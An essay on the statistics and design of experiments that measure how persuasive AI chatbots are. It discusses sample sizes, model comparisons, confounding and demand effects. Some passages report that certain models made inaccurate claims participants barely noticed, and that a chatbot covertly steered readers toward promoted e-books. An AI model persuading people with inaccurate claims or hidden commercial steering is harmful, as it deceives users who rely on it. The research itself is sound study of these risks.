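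The 697 stances are still not a random sample of the issues people argue about. GPT-4o wrote nearly half of the candidates and filtered the rest, and the issues a language model readily generates are probably ones for which it can produce many arguments. The filter also removed very local questions, for which a chatbot might have few facts. The average effect may therefore be a poor guide to how well an AI would argue about a local issue such as a village bypass.

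### Obscure and one-sided issues

Obscure issues tend to produce large effects because people who have never thought about an issue know little that could counter a chatbot's facts. Using obscure issues could also change the ranking of models, because a model that relies on information may lose some of its lead on a familiar issue such as abortion.

One-sided issues can also make models harder to compare. Before the treatment in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, average support for the $15 minimum wage was about 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for in-state tuition. The chatbots argued against the minimum wage. If they had argued for it, a ceiling effect could have made a strong model look much like a weak one.

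One-sidedness also affects how many people change sides. The chatbots' average effects on the minimum wage and tuition were similar (0.52 and 0.57 on the five-point scale), but a smaller share of people changed sides on the minimum wage, probably because its strong supporters had to cross most of the scale to count as opponents.

In the second experiment, so few people initially opposed the minimum wage that the estimate of Claude's effect on them had a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for supporters. When most people hold the same view on an issue, a study that needs to measure effects on both sides should recruit extra people from the smaller side.

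### Prompts and model versions

The instructions given to a chatbot are also a sample from many possibilities. Chen and colleagues instructed half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information, then averaged the results. The choice of prompt can reverse the models' ranking. In the second experiment, GPT-5 moved a net 20.4% of people to the chatbot's side with the plain prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 17.4%. With the information prompt, the figures were 11.0% for GPT-5 and 20.3% for Claude.

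Claude ranks first when results are averaged over both prompts. But a campaign would use whichever prompt worked best for its model, and with their best prompts the two models are practically tied, at 20.4 and 20.3 percentage points. A comparison of models should therefore specify whether it compares average performance across prompts or best performance.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned one of eight prompts at random and found that the information prompt was the most persuasive, scoring 2.3 points higher than a basic instruction on their 0 to 100 scale. This may conflict less with Chen and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the two studies used mostly different models and the information prompt's advantage depends on the model.

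The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 19 models, from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Across these models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. Because this estimate is about models in general, its precision depends on the number and variety of models as well as the number of participants. Nine of the 13 models in Study 1 belonged to the Qwen family. Among models that commercial developers had fine-tuned in their own ways, the estimated gain for the same increase in compute was only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9).

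Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. That difference is slightly larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in training computation. An experiment with one model from each company therefore provides little evidence about which company makes the most persuasive models.

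### How many people?

Once the issues, prompts and models are settled, the number of people needed in each group to compare two averages is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²(1 − r²) / Δ²

Here σ is the SD of the answers, r is the correlation between pretest and posttest, and Δ is the true difference, in points, that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is Δ. The factor 1 − r² accounts for the pretest, which reduces the number of participants needed.

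With σ = 28 and r = 0.8, the formula gives:

| True difference | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 45 |
| 5 points | 180 |
| 2 points | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 4,400 |
| 0.43 points | 24,000 |

Halving the difference a study must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. A persuasive AI often beats a neutral chat by about 10 points, so a small study can show that it works. Two good models may differ by only 2 points, and the same study would be far too small to rank them. The difference in the last row is the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found when the AI received personal information about the participant.

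They could detect such a small effect because they randomized the model, the prompt and the use of personal information within the same conversations, so each conversation counted towards several comparisons. It is harder to find out whether one factor changes the effect of another. To detect that a prompt raises one model's effect by 2 points more than another's, a study needs four times as many people as it does to detect a 2-point difference between the models.

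The formula also leaves out the error that comes from testing only some issues. If the gap between two models varies across issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, a study of two issues estimates the average gap with a standard error of at least 2.1 points, whether it has 1,100 or 100,000 people per group.

### Is Claude Sonnet 4 more persuasive than GPT-4.1?

Chen and colleagues' first experiment shows how to test such a difference. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points (standard error 1.4) and GPT-4.1 by 19.0 (standard error 1.3). The gap is 3.4 points. If the two errors were independent, its standard error would be:

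√(1.4² + 1.3²) = 1.9 points

That gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. But the errors are not independent, because both effects use the same placebo group. Write C, G and P for the average outcomes after talking to Claude, after talking to GPT-4.1 and after the placebo video. Then:

(C − P) − (G − P) = C − G

If the placebo group happened to score a point too low, both models would look a point too persuasive, and the gap between them would be unaffected. The correct standard error removes the placebo group's variance V from both effects:

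√(1.4² + 1.3² − 2V)

On the immigration issue, about 2,000 people saw the placebo video and about 1,000 talked to each model. The placebo group therefore contributes roughly a third of each effect's variance, which makes V about 0.6. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the p-value to about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's lead runs from 0.4 to 6.4 points.

Researchers with access to the data can skip this correction and compare the two models' posttest averages directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the versions of GPT-4o. In the example, the placebo group was about twice as large as each model's group, which is close to ideal for comparing four models with one control condition. If the goal were only to rank the models, most of the placebo participants would be more useful in the model groups.

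### Multiple comparisons and exaggerated winners

Four models make six pairs. If all four were equally persuasive and researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, they would find at least one significant difference about 20% of the time. Nineteen models make 171 pairs, so if those models were also equally persuasive, the same tests would produce eight or nine false differences on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six pairs, the p-value has to be below 0.008. Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 on immigration would not meet this threshold, but its 4.2-point lead on the minimum wage would, with a p-value of about 0.002. Researchers who had named this pair in advance as their one comparison of interest would not need the correction.

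Chance usually inflates the score of the model that ranks first. In the immigration experiment, chance alone would have produced a gap of about 2.2 points between the highest and lowest of four equally persuasive models, and the actual gap was 3.6 points. The inflation is much larger in small studies. Suppose the true difference between two models is 2 points and each group has 100 people. With the SD and correlation used above, only a difference of at least 4.7 points would be significant, so any study that found the better model significantly ahead would report more than twice its true lead.

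Repeating a comparison is a good safeguard against chance results. In Chen and colleagues' two experiments, a Claude model came first in five of the six comparisons on the yes-or-no outcome. If all the models were equally persuasive, some developer would do this well only about 2% of the time. On the full five-point scale, Claude came first in four of the six, which some developer would match by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence that Claude leads is therefore reasonable on the yes-or-no outcome and weak on the five-point scale, and it applies to an equal mix of two prompts.

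Researchers can also choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information. A statistical model predicted each conversation's effect from data that did not include that conversation. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the actual effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Picking the 500 conversations after which people's opinions had moved most would have produced a far higher and almost meaningless figure.

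### Repeated conversations and human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. Two conversations with the same person give less information than conversations with two people, because someone who is easily persuaded once is likely to be easily persuaded again. If each person has m conversations and the results correlate at ρ, the variance of the average rises by a factor of:

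1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person has two conversations and the results correlate at 0.2, 2,000 conversations give about as much information as 1,670 with separate people. The correlation can help a comparison of models if each person talks to both, on different issues and in random order, because a persuadable person then raises both averages and the gap stays the same. However, the first conversation may change how people respond to the second, for example by making them suspicious.

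The same applies to human persuaders. In the experiment with professional canvassers, 19 people held all the human conversations. Suppose each of them talked to 50 participants, and differences in skill produced a correlation of 0.02 between conversations with the same canvasser. The variance of the estimate would nearly double, since 1 + 49 × 0.02 is 1.98. Extra conversations with the same 19 people would help less and less, so a much more precise estimate for canvassers in general would require more canvassers.

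That experiment's regression allowed for differences between persuaders, so its confidence interval for AI's lead includes the uncertainty they create. But no regression can show how canvassers from other firms would have done. Chen and colleagues' video on immigration is the extreme case, with a sample of one advocate.

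## What is the treatment when every conversation is different?

A chatbot writes new text for every participant, whereas a campaign video is the same for everyone, so readers of a study can watch it and see what produced the effect. Researchers choose a model and a prompt and randomly assign people to them, but each participant's messages also shape the conversation. In the first experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on frontier models, participants typed a median of only 68 words, but those words could affect everything the chatbot wrote afterwards. Because a language model's output is also partly random, two people who typed the same thing could still read different arguments.

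Two equations describe the situation:

T = f(Z, U, e)

Y = h(T, U)

Participants are randomly assigned a model and prompt, but what they read and how quickly it arrives also depend on chance in the model's wording and on their own traits, such as knowledge, patience and open-mindedness. Random assignment makes the model and prompt independent of those traits. The difference between the groups' average opinions afterwards therefore estimates the effect of assigning that model and prompt, averaged over the conversations it produces with these participants. However, people whose conversations contained many facts may still differ from people whose conversations contained few, because the conversations themselves were not randomly assigned.

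An effect can also change with the participants, even if they would all react identically to the same text. People paid to type full sentences give a chatbot more to answer than someone who types only "no" and "don't care", so the same model and prompt would produce different text for each.

### What changes along with the persuader

Replacing a human persuader with an AI changes many things at once. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' messages in Study 1 averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (UBC Science, 2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by human persuaders in discussions of choices such as going vegan. GPT-4 also made more arguments, used more long words, agreed with participants more often and recommended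 specific vegan brands, while the humans were better at asking questions.

The accuracy of claims also varied in the experiments with debaters. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. Participants hardly noticed these differences. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

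A model may also refuse to argue for a position. Suppose it moves people 10 points when it cooperates, but refuses one participant in five and has no effect on them. The average effect of assigning the model is then 8 points. Excluding the refused conversations would give 10 only if the people who triggered refusals were as persuadable as the rest, which is doubtful if hostile comments triggered the refusals. This problem did not arise in Chen and colleagues' first experiment because the chatbots accepted the task in every conversation.

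Developers can change a model without changing its name, and the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points show how much this can matter. If they update one partway through a study, the result is an average over two models, and nobody can repeat the experiment with either unless the researchers recorded the version.

### When open-minded people draw out more facts

Transcripts can mislead researchers about which part of the bundle persuades. In an invented example, half of the participants are open-minded and ask many questions, which draws more facts out of any persuader. They also move 8 points further than the others, whatever they hear. The AI moves everyone 2 points further than a human does because it replies faster, and the facts have no effect. Participants whose transcripts contain more facts would still tend to move further, so the facts could appear to be what persuaded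 them.

| Persuader and participant | Facts in the conversation | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI, open-minded | 30 | 14 points |
| AI, closed-minded | 20 | 6 points |
| Human, open-minded | 20 | 12 points |
| Human, closed-minded | 10 | 4 points |

Among people who talked to the AI, those whose conversations contained ten more facts changed their opinions by 8 points more. A researcher who took this correlation in the transcripts to be causal would conclude that each fact adds 0.8 points of opinion change, when its true effect is zero.

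The randomized comparison correctly shows the AI ahead by 2 points, since it moves people 10 points on average and the humans move them 8. If the researcher tries to make the comparison fairer by using only conversations with 20 facts, the AI's average falls to 6 and the humans' rises to 12, because everyone left in the AI group is closed-minded and everyone left in the human group is open-minded. A regression that adjusts for the number of facts has the same problem and also puts the humans 6 points ahead.

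Post-treatment bias can arise when researchers select participants based on something the treatment may have influenced, or adjust for it in the analysis. Adjusting for a pretest is safe because people answer it before the treatment.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues did not have to rely on transcripts alone to test whether speed and length gave AI its advantage. In Study 2, they randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write and wait like a debater. Software delayed its messages by an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models that were told to write about 51 words often wrote too much or too little. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day:

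ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

The next requested length is (E − p × M) / (1 − p), where E is the target average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. With a target of 51 words, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the next request would be for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The final average was 55 words. This method matches the debaters' average length but not the length of each message.

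| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed-down AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before a message | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Lead over coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 0.0 pp | |

The debaters' claim count is a rough calculation from the effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims, or 54%.

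The restrictions reduced AI's effect by 4.2 pp (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and removed its lead over the coached debaters (−1.7 to 1.6). Assignment was random, so the reduction can be attributed to the restrictions. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so people giving up on a slow partner does not explain the reduction.

The experiment cannot show whether length or delay mattered more, because it changed both at once:

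| | Immediate reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Long messages | Tested | Not tested |
| Short messages | Not tested | Tested |

Short messages leave less room for arguments. A delay gives participants a minute and a half to think of objections or lose interest. Adding the two missing conditions would show how much each change matters alone and whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a long message might lose its advantage if the reader had time to find flaws in it.

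With the restrictions, participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 0 to 100 scale. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the restrictions worked mainly by reducing information. That is plausible, but participants might also have rated the arguments as weaker because they were less persuaded.

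### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly explain AI's persuasiveness by the many factual claims it makes. Their strongest evidence is that the number of claims closely tracks persuasion across 13 conditions (R² = 0.89). This is more convincing than a comparison of individual conversations because random assignment within each study gives the conditions similar mixes of people. Differences in open-mindedness therefore can't easily explain why one condition has more claims than another.

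But the conditions differ in other ways that could produce the same correlation. Unrestricted AI made the most claims, and it also wrote the longest messages and replied fastest. If speed were the real cause, claims would still predict persuasion well. The correlation is about as strong among the human groups alone (0.89), but the two studies had only four such groups. If claims and persuasion were unrelated, four groups would still show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

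The slowed-down AI's result also doesn't fully fit the explanation, because it made well over twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If persuasion rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of claims, from the debaters' 5 to the unrestricted AI's 37, the slowed-down AI should have led the debaters by nearly 2 percentage points. Its message length and delay were close to theirs, so the tie suggests that length or speed explains at least part of the unrestricted AI's lead. Alternatively, the debaters may have made up for having fewer facts, for instance by choosing better ones.

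Hackenburg and colleagues also compared individual conversations. When they controlled for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders shrank to 0.9 pp, or 1.4 pp with the slowed-down AI included, and neither difference was significant. When they included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. We would expect these results if claims were the cause. But both analyses adjust for the number of claims, which participants helped to determine during the conversation, so post-treatment bias could have affected the results.

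The randomized restrictions show that making an AI's replies shorter and slower makes it less persuasive. Given the correlation, this may well be because the AI makes fewer claims, but confirming that would require an experiment that varies the number of claims while keeping length and delay the same.

### Who do people think they are talking to?

People may respond differently to an AI simply because they know it is one. The interview *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarizes a 2026 paper by Tomaino and S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* whose studies tested this. All participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with an LLM that argued against their initial position. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant.

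People argued less and were persuaded more when they believed their partner was an AI. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they think it can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded.

Because the researchers assigned the label, these studies can show that it affected persuasion. They give weaker evidence that arguing less was the reason, since participants chose how much to argue. Someone who finds the first reply convincing will probably argue less and also end up more persuaded. The label can also change what the LLM writes, because a participant who raises no objections gives it nothing to rebut. The two groups talked to the same model but did not necessarily read the same arguments.

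An experiment that only measures what people believe about their partner provides weaker evidence about the effect of those beliefs than one that assigns the beliefs. Reason reported on debates in which participants agreed more with their opponents when they believed they were debating an AI. Perhaps the belief made them more receptive, as Tomaino's results suggest. But a long, well-informed argument could both persuade people and make them suspect a machine wrote it.

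Other studies had different results. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article in Tech Policy Press about tests of ChatGPT on strongly held beliefs, reports little evidence that its identity as an AI drove persuasion. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a study with 554 participants, found that chatbots reduced these beliefs despite people perceiving them as AI, which suggests that the label can even be a handicap. The topics may explain some of the disagreement. Whether to exercise in the morning is largely a matter of taste, and people can argue about it without knowing much, while a belief about a conspiracy may depend more on whether someone can answer a specific piece of evidence.

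The slowed-down AI seemed more human to participants than the unrestricted one. If Tomaino's finding about the label extends to political issues, seeming more human could by itself have made the slowed-down AI less persuasive.

### Separating tailoring from interaction

A chatbot can also adapt its message to the participant's background as well as to what they type, and it's easy to confuse the two. Argyle and colleagues used several treatments to tell them apart. They ran two experiments in May 2024 with 1,862 and 1,819 US participants, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial opinion in one of four ways:

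| Treatment | Received personal information | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | No |
| Microtargeted message | Yes | No |
| Direct persuasion | Yes | Six turns |
| Motivational interview | Yes | Six turns, without new arguments |

Control groups read a message or chatted about board games. The personal information included age, religion, income and party. In a motivational interview, the persuader asks questions that encourage people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

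Comparing the generic and microtargeted messages isolates the effect of tailoring. The best test of interaction compares the microtargeted message with direct persuasion, because GPT-4 had personal information in both. This test is imperfect because the prompt for the conversation also suggested a series of persuasive tactics. Comparing the generic message with direct persuasion would combine the effects of tailoring and interaction.

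Most of the treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale. Neither tailoring nor interaction clearly added to the effect of a generic message, although the researchers estimated they could detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. The motivational interview was often the least effective treatment, which is consistent with the idea that people need to hear new arguments.

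The design doesn't include a conversation without personal information, so it can't show whether tailoring helps more in a conversation than in a single message. It might, because in the debates that Reason described, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time when it had personal information, and about as persuasive when it didn't. But the much larger experiments on 707 issue stances also used conversations, and personal information added only 0.43 points there, so any extra benefit is probably small or depends on the setting.

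Argyle and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had followed its instructions. They converted each text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then reduced these to two dimensions and plotted them. The texts clustered by treatment. When GPT-4o summarized each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly across treatments. The presentation therefore differed, while the central argument stayed much the same. The number and quality of facts could also have differed, since a one-sentence summary leaves them out.

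### Better ways to study what persuades

Randomizing the prompt is the simplest improvement, because it gives a causal estimate for an instruction that someone could actually use. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the feature named in the instruction. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to rely on information, its persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other three models in the experiment became 0.7 to 1.8 points more persuasive. The drop doesn't show that facts make GPT-4.1 less persuasive, because the prompt may have made its replies dull or changed which facts it chose.

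The same caution applies to tone. Hruschka and Appel (2026) randomly assigned 1,035 US adults to a chatbot that was firm and direct, one that was more accepting, or one that discussed an unrelated topic. The accepting chatbot also asked questions, so a difference between its effects and those of the firm one could come from its tone or its questions.

Manipulation checks help if they cover more than the intended change. A study of whether facts persuade should report the number of factual claims in each condition, along with length, delay, accuracy, tone and refusals. If only the number of claims differs, the evidence that facts caused any difference in persuasion is much stronger. Researchers should also use a fixed model version where the developer offers one, record the version for every conversation, and run all conditions at the same time so that an unexpected update affects them equally.

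A more precise approach randomizes the text within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the model could write two replies of equal length, one with statistics and one without, and the software could send one at random. Participants' earlier behaviour can't bias this comparison, because it can't influence which version they get. The result would apply to one reply at one point in the conversation, so researchers would need to repeat the procedure at different turns to learn about effects at other points.

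Chen and colleagues identified persuasion strategies from the transcripts instead of defining them in advance. This can reveal unexpected tactics, but testing many of them makes chance findings more likely. Researchers can guard against this by developing the categories on one part of the transcripts and testing them on another, which is called held-out coding. The coder, whether a person or a machine, should not know how much each participant's opinion changed. Held-out coding does not rule out confounding, because open-minded people may draw out more facts and also change their minds more easily in both parts of the data.

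Statistical methods for estimating the effects of text can adjust for what researchers knew about the participant before each AI reply, such as their pretest answer and what they had typed so far. This works only if nothing unmeasured influences both the reply and the participant's final opinion. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong such an influence would have to be to explain the result.

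Another method uses the random assignment as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the text. The restrictions on AI in Study 2 reduced the number of claims by about 25 per conversation and persuasion by 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim. This estimate is correct only if the restrictions affected opinions solely by reducing the number of claims, but a 92-second wait for every reply could easily have had its own effect.

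## Do participants say what they think researchers want to hear?

Random assignment can show that a conversation changed people's answers, but not that it changed their opinions, because some people may have answered differently just to be helpful. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that participants try to be "good subjects". They pick up clues from the recruitment notice, the materials and the staff about what the researchers expect, and then behave accordingly. A change in answers produced this way is a demand effect. It differs from social desirability bias, where people give the answer that makes them look good, whatever the researchers expect.

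AI persuasion studies seem vulnerable to this problem. A participant might rate their support for a policy at 40 out of 100, spend 14 minutes with a chatbot that argues for the policy, and then answer the same question again. They can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to move. They may also feel that it would be polite to move a few points toward the chatbot's position after such a long conversation, and doing so has no consequences for them.

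Open advocacy between the pretest and posttest is probably a bigger worry than asking the same question twice. Jordan and colleagues found that a pretest makes the effects of brief messages smaller, whereas participants trying to help the researchers would have made them larger.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) looked for demand effects by trying to create them. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, recruited through the survey company Qualtrics and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs.

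| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What participants answered |
|---|---|---|
| Rally | Whether a news article stressed a white supremacist group's right to free speech | Whether they would allow the group's rally |
| Partisan news | Which outlet offered a news story | Which story they would read |
| Military force | Whether a country developing nuclear weapons was a democracy | Whether they supported using force against it |
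| Welfare | Whether a welfare recipient was unlucky or lazy | Whether they would restrict access to welfare |
| Job application | Whether the applicant's name was stereotypically white or African American | Whether they would offer an interview |

Before the experiment, a random subset of participants learned something about its purpose. Some got a hint and others an explicit statement of the hypothesis. In one survey, the statement claimed that the researchers expected a positive effect for some people and a negative effect for others. In three later surveys, some people also read that they would earn a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. The demand effect is the difference between two treatment effects:

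Demand effect = (effect with the cue) − (effect without the cue)

Without the bonus, the cues did not make people confirm the hypotheses. In one partisan news experiment, they made people slightly less likely to do so, but this did not replicate. With the bonus, the effect in the military force experiment grew by 14 percentage points among MTurk workers, and the effect in the welfare experiment grew by 5 points, a borderline significant increase. The Qualtrics participants did not respond to the bonus. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people in online surveys rarely produce demand effects and seem largely unable to do so.

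Inattention may explain much of this. Without a cue, 33% of people picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the partisan news experiment, although people had read the statement minutes earlier. If people who knew the hypothesis shifted their answers by 10 points to confirm it, a cue that informed 19 more people in every hundred would increase the average effect by just 1.9 points, which a survey of about 1,400 people could easily miss.

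The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) contrasts Mummolo and Peterson's conclusion with Sood's argument that demand effects are absent only because participants pay so little attention to the experiment. If Sood is right, their absence in surveys offers little reassurance about chatbot studies, which require people to read and type. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants' first messages averaged about 32 words, and their messages shortened by only one or two words per round.

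Mummolo and Peterson also checked whether participants who guess the hypothesis inflate the results. They identified participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first experiment without a cue, and compared their responses in the second experiment with everyone else's. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among those who had guessed correctly, on a 0 to 100 scale, with a standard error of 4. They made up 38% of the sample, so if demand effects caused the whole difference, they would have inflated the average effect by 2 to 3 points.

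Mummolo and Peterson call this estimate conservative, but it treats the 6 points as exact. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 14 points, which would mean an inflation of about 5 points. An AI that moves people 10 points further than a neutral chat would still be persuasive after either deduction, but its effect could be only half as large as measured.

### Putting bounds on demand

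De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimate a range for the average answer people would give if they were not influenced by what they think researchers want. They tell one group that the researchers hope for high answers and another that they hope for low ones. If each cue is at least as strong as any such influence already present, the average without that influence lies between the two groups' averages. They tested the method in seven experiments with eleven standard laboratory games and around 19,000 participants.

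In a persuasion study, both the persuasion and control groups would need the two cues. Here are some invented posttest averages on a 0 to 100 scale:

| | No cue | "We expect support to rise" | "We expect support to fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 62 | 63 | 59 |
| Neutral chat | 52 | 53 | 50 |

The ordinary estimate of the effect is 62 − 52 = 10 points. Without demand effects, the average after the persuasive chat would be between 59 and 63, and the average after the neutral chat would be between 50 and 53. The effect is therefore between 59 − 53 = 6 and 63 − 50 = 13 points.

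This range is wide because it allows demand to push the two groups in opposite directions. If researchers assume that a chat about gardening creates no pressure to answer either way, they can use the neutral group's uncued average of 52. The lower bound is then 59 − 52 = 7 points.

The sample averages also contain chance error, so the bounds need confidence intervals. The online appendix to *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* describes a package that calculates these intervals in Stata, a statistics program.

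According to Mummolo and Peterson, de Quidt and colleagues found only modest demand effects in their games. A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

### Does this apply to a 14-minute conversation?

The bounds hold only if the cues are strong enough to outweigh any pressure already there. Suppose that six turns of argument make people add 6 points to their answers out of politeness, and that a sentence about the researchers expecting lower support removes only 3. In the table, the demand-free average after the persuasive chat would then be 56, but the method would put it between 59 and 63. A single sentence may well be strong enough in a short survey, but it may not be after a quarter of an hour of argument with a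 chatbot.

A cue can also change how persuasive the conversation is. Someone who reads that the researchers expect support to fall may look harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and end up less convinced. The difference between the cued groups would then include real differences in opinion. Warnings about AI persuasion are similarly ambiguous, because they may make people more critical or lead them to think the researchers hope they will resist.

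Mummolo and Peterson suggest several reasons why survey participants struggle to give researchers the answers they want. Participants see only one condition and have to imagine the others, the experiment is mixed in with unrelated questions, and no researcher is present to give unintended cues. Long chats weaken all three protections. Participants can tell that their second answer will be compared with their first, the conversation is the main task, and the chatbot makes its position clear in every message.

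Their evidence about willingness may carry over better. Even MTurk workers, whose income depends on researchers approving their work, made no special effort to confirm a hypothesis unless they were paid to. But those workers had no conversation partner to disappoint. A participant who wants to be polite to a chatbot may move the slider without thinking about the researchers.

Researchers can try to hide the purpose of the study. Lin and colleagues told participants that they wanted to see how humans and AI interact, that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that people should be open and honest. This may have made participants feel freer to disagree, but they must soon have noticed that the AI favoured one candidate.

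Lin and colleagues added these details to their paper after two referees asked how they had introduced the AI. None of the referees in the published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, named demand effects, but some raised closely related problems. One asked for evidence of real behaviour. Another pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had switched sides. Lin and colleagues responded with results from a separate question about voting. In Canada and Poland, their AIs had moved people who initially favoured another candidate by about 10 percentage points on that question. Naming a different candidate is a much bigger concession than moving two points on a slider, though neither has consequences for the participant.

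### Effects that last

About a third of the persuasive effect in the US election experiment remained after more than a month, so demand is very unlikely to explain all of it. For demand to last that long, participants would have to remember which position the chatbot argued for and still want to go along with it, yet many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not identify a hypothesis minutes after reading it.

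Persistence says much less about how large the demand effect was at the start. Let P be the real change in opinion straight after the chat, D the demand effect, and s the share of the real change that lasts:

Immediate effect = P + D

Later effect = s × P

An immediate effect of 12 points that falls to 4 points is compatible with very different values:

| Real change (P) | Demand (D) | Share that lasts (s) | Later effect |
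|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | One-third | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | Half | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | All | 4 |

The effect measured later is a lower limit for the real change, provided that participants' later answers aren't affected by what they think researchers want to hear and that real changes in opinion don't grow with time. In this example, at least 4 of the 12 points are real. The other 8 could be persuasion that wore off or answers given out of politeness.

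### Making it costly to please

AI's effects on petition signatures and donations are harder to explain as attempts to please researchers, because someone who only wants to be agreeable has less reason to give away money or share an email address. Even small sums can matter to people who take surveys for pay, as the $0.25 bonuses showed. Still, some participants may have donated to look generous, and a real effect on behaviour doesn't prove that the effect on attitudes was equally real.

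In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books for promotion.

| Condition | Chose a promoted book |
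|---|---|
| Search engine that listed promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose promoted books | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

The warning and labels reduced the persuasion rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.47). Salvi and colleagues conclude that this kind of transparency may not protect consumers. But the uncorrected 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels could have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

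The comparison also doesn't test for demand effects. The warning told people what the chatbot was trying to do, but not what the researchers hoped to find. Some participants might have taken the warning as a request to resist and others as a request to play along, and these reactions could cancel out.

Participants' failure to notice the promotion is better evidence against demand effects. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade, 22.3% of participants reported any bias. Even if all of them chose a promoted book to be helpful, 38.9% of participants chose one without reporting bias. That is half of those who reported no bias, far more than the 22.4% who chose a promoted book with the search engine. Some people may have sensed that the chatbot was promoting certain books without calling it bias, so this doesn't rule out demand effects, but deliberate helpfulness is unlikely to explain most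 of the effect.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. If they had picked promoted books only to please someone, they should have been more likely to take the money. The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the five conditions, with no significant differences. This suggests that participants valued the books the chatbot recommended about as much as books they had found with less help, although most participants in every condition took the dollar.

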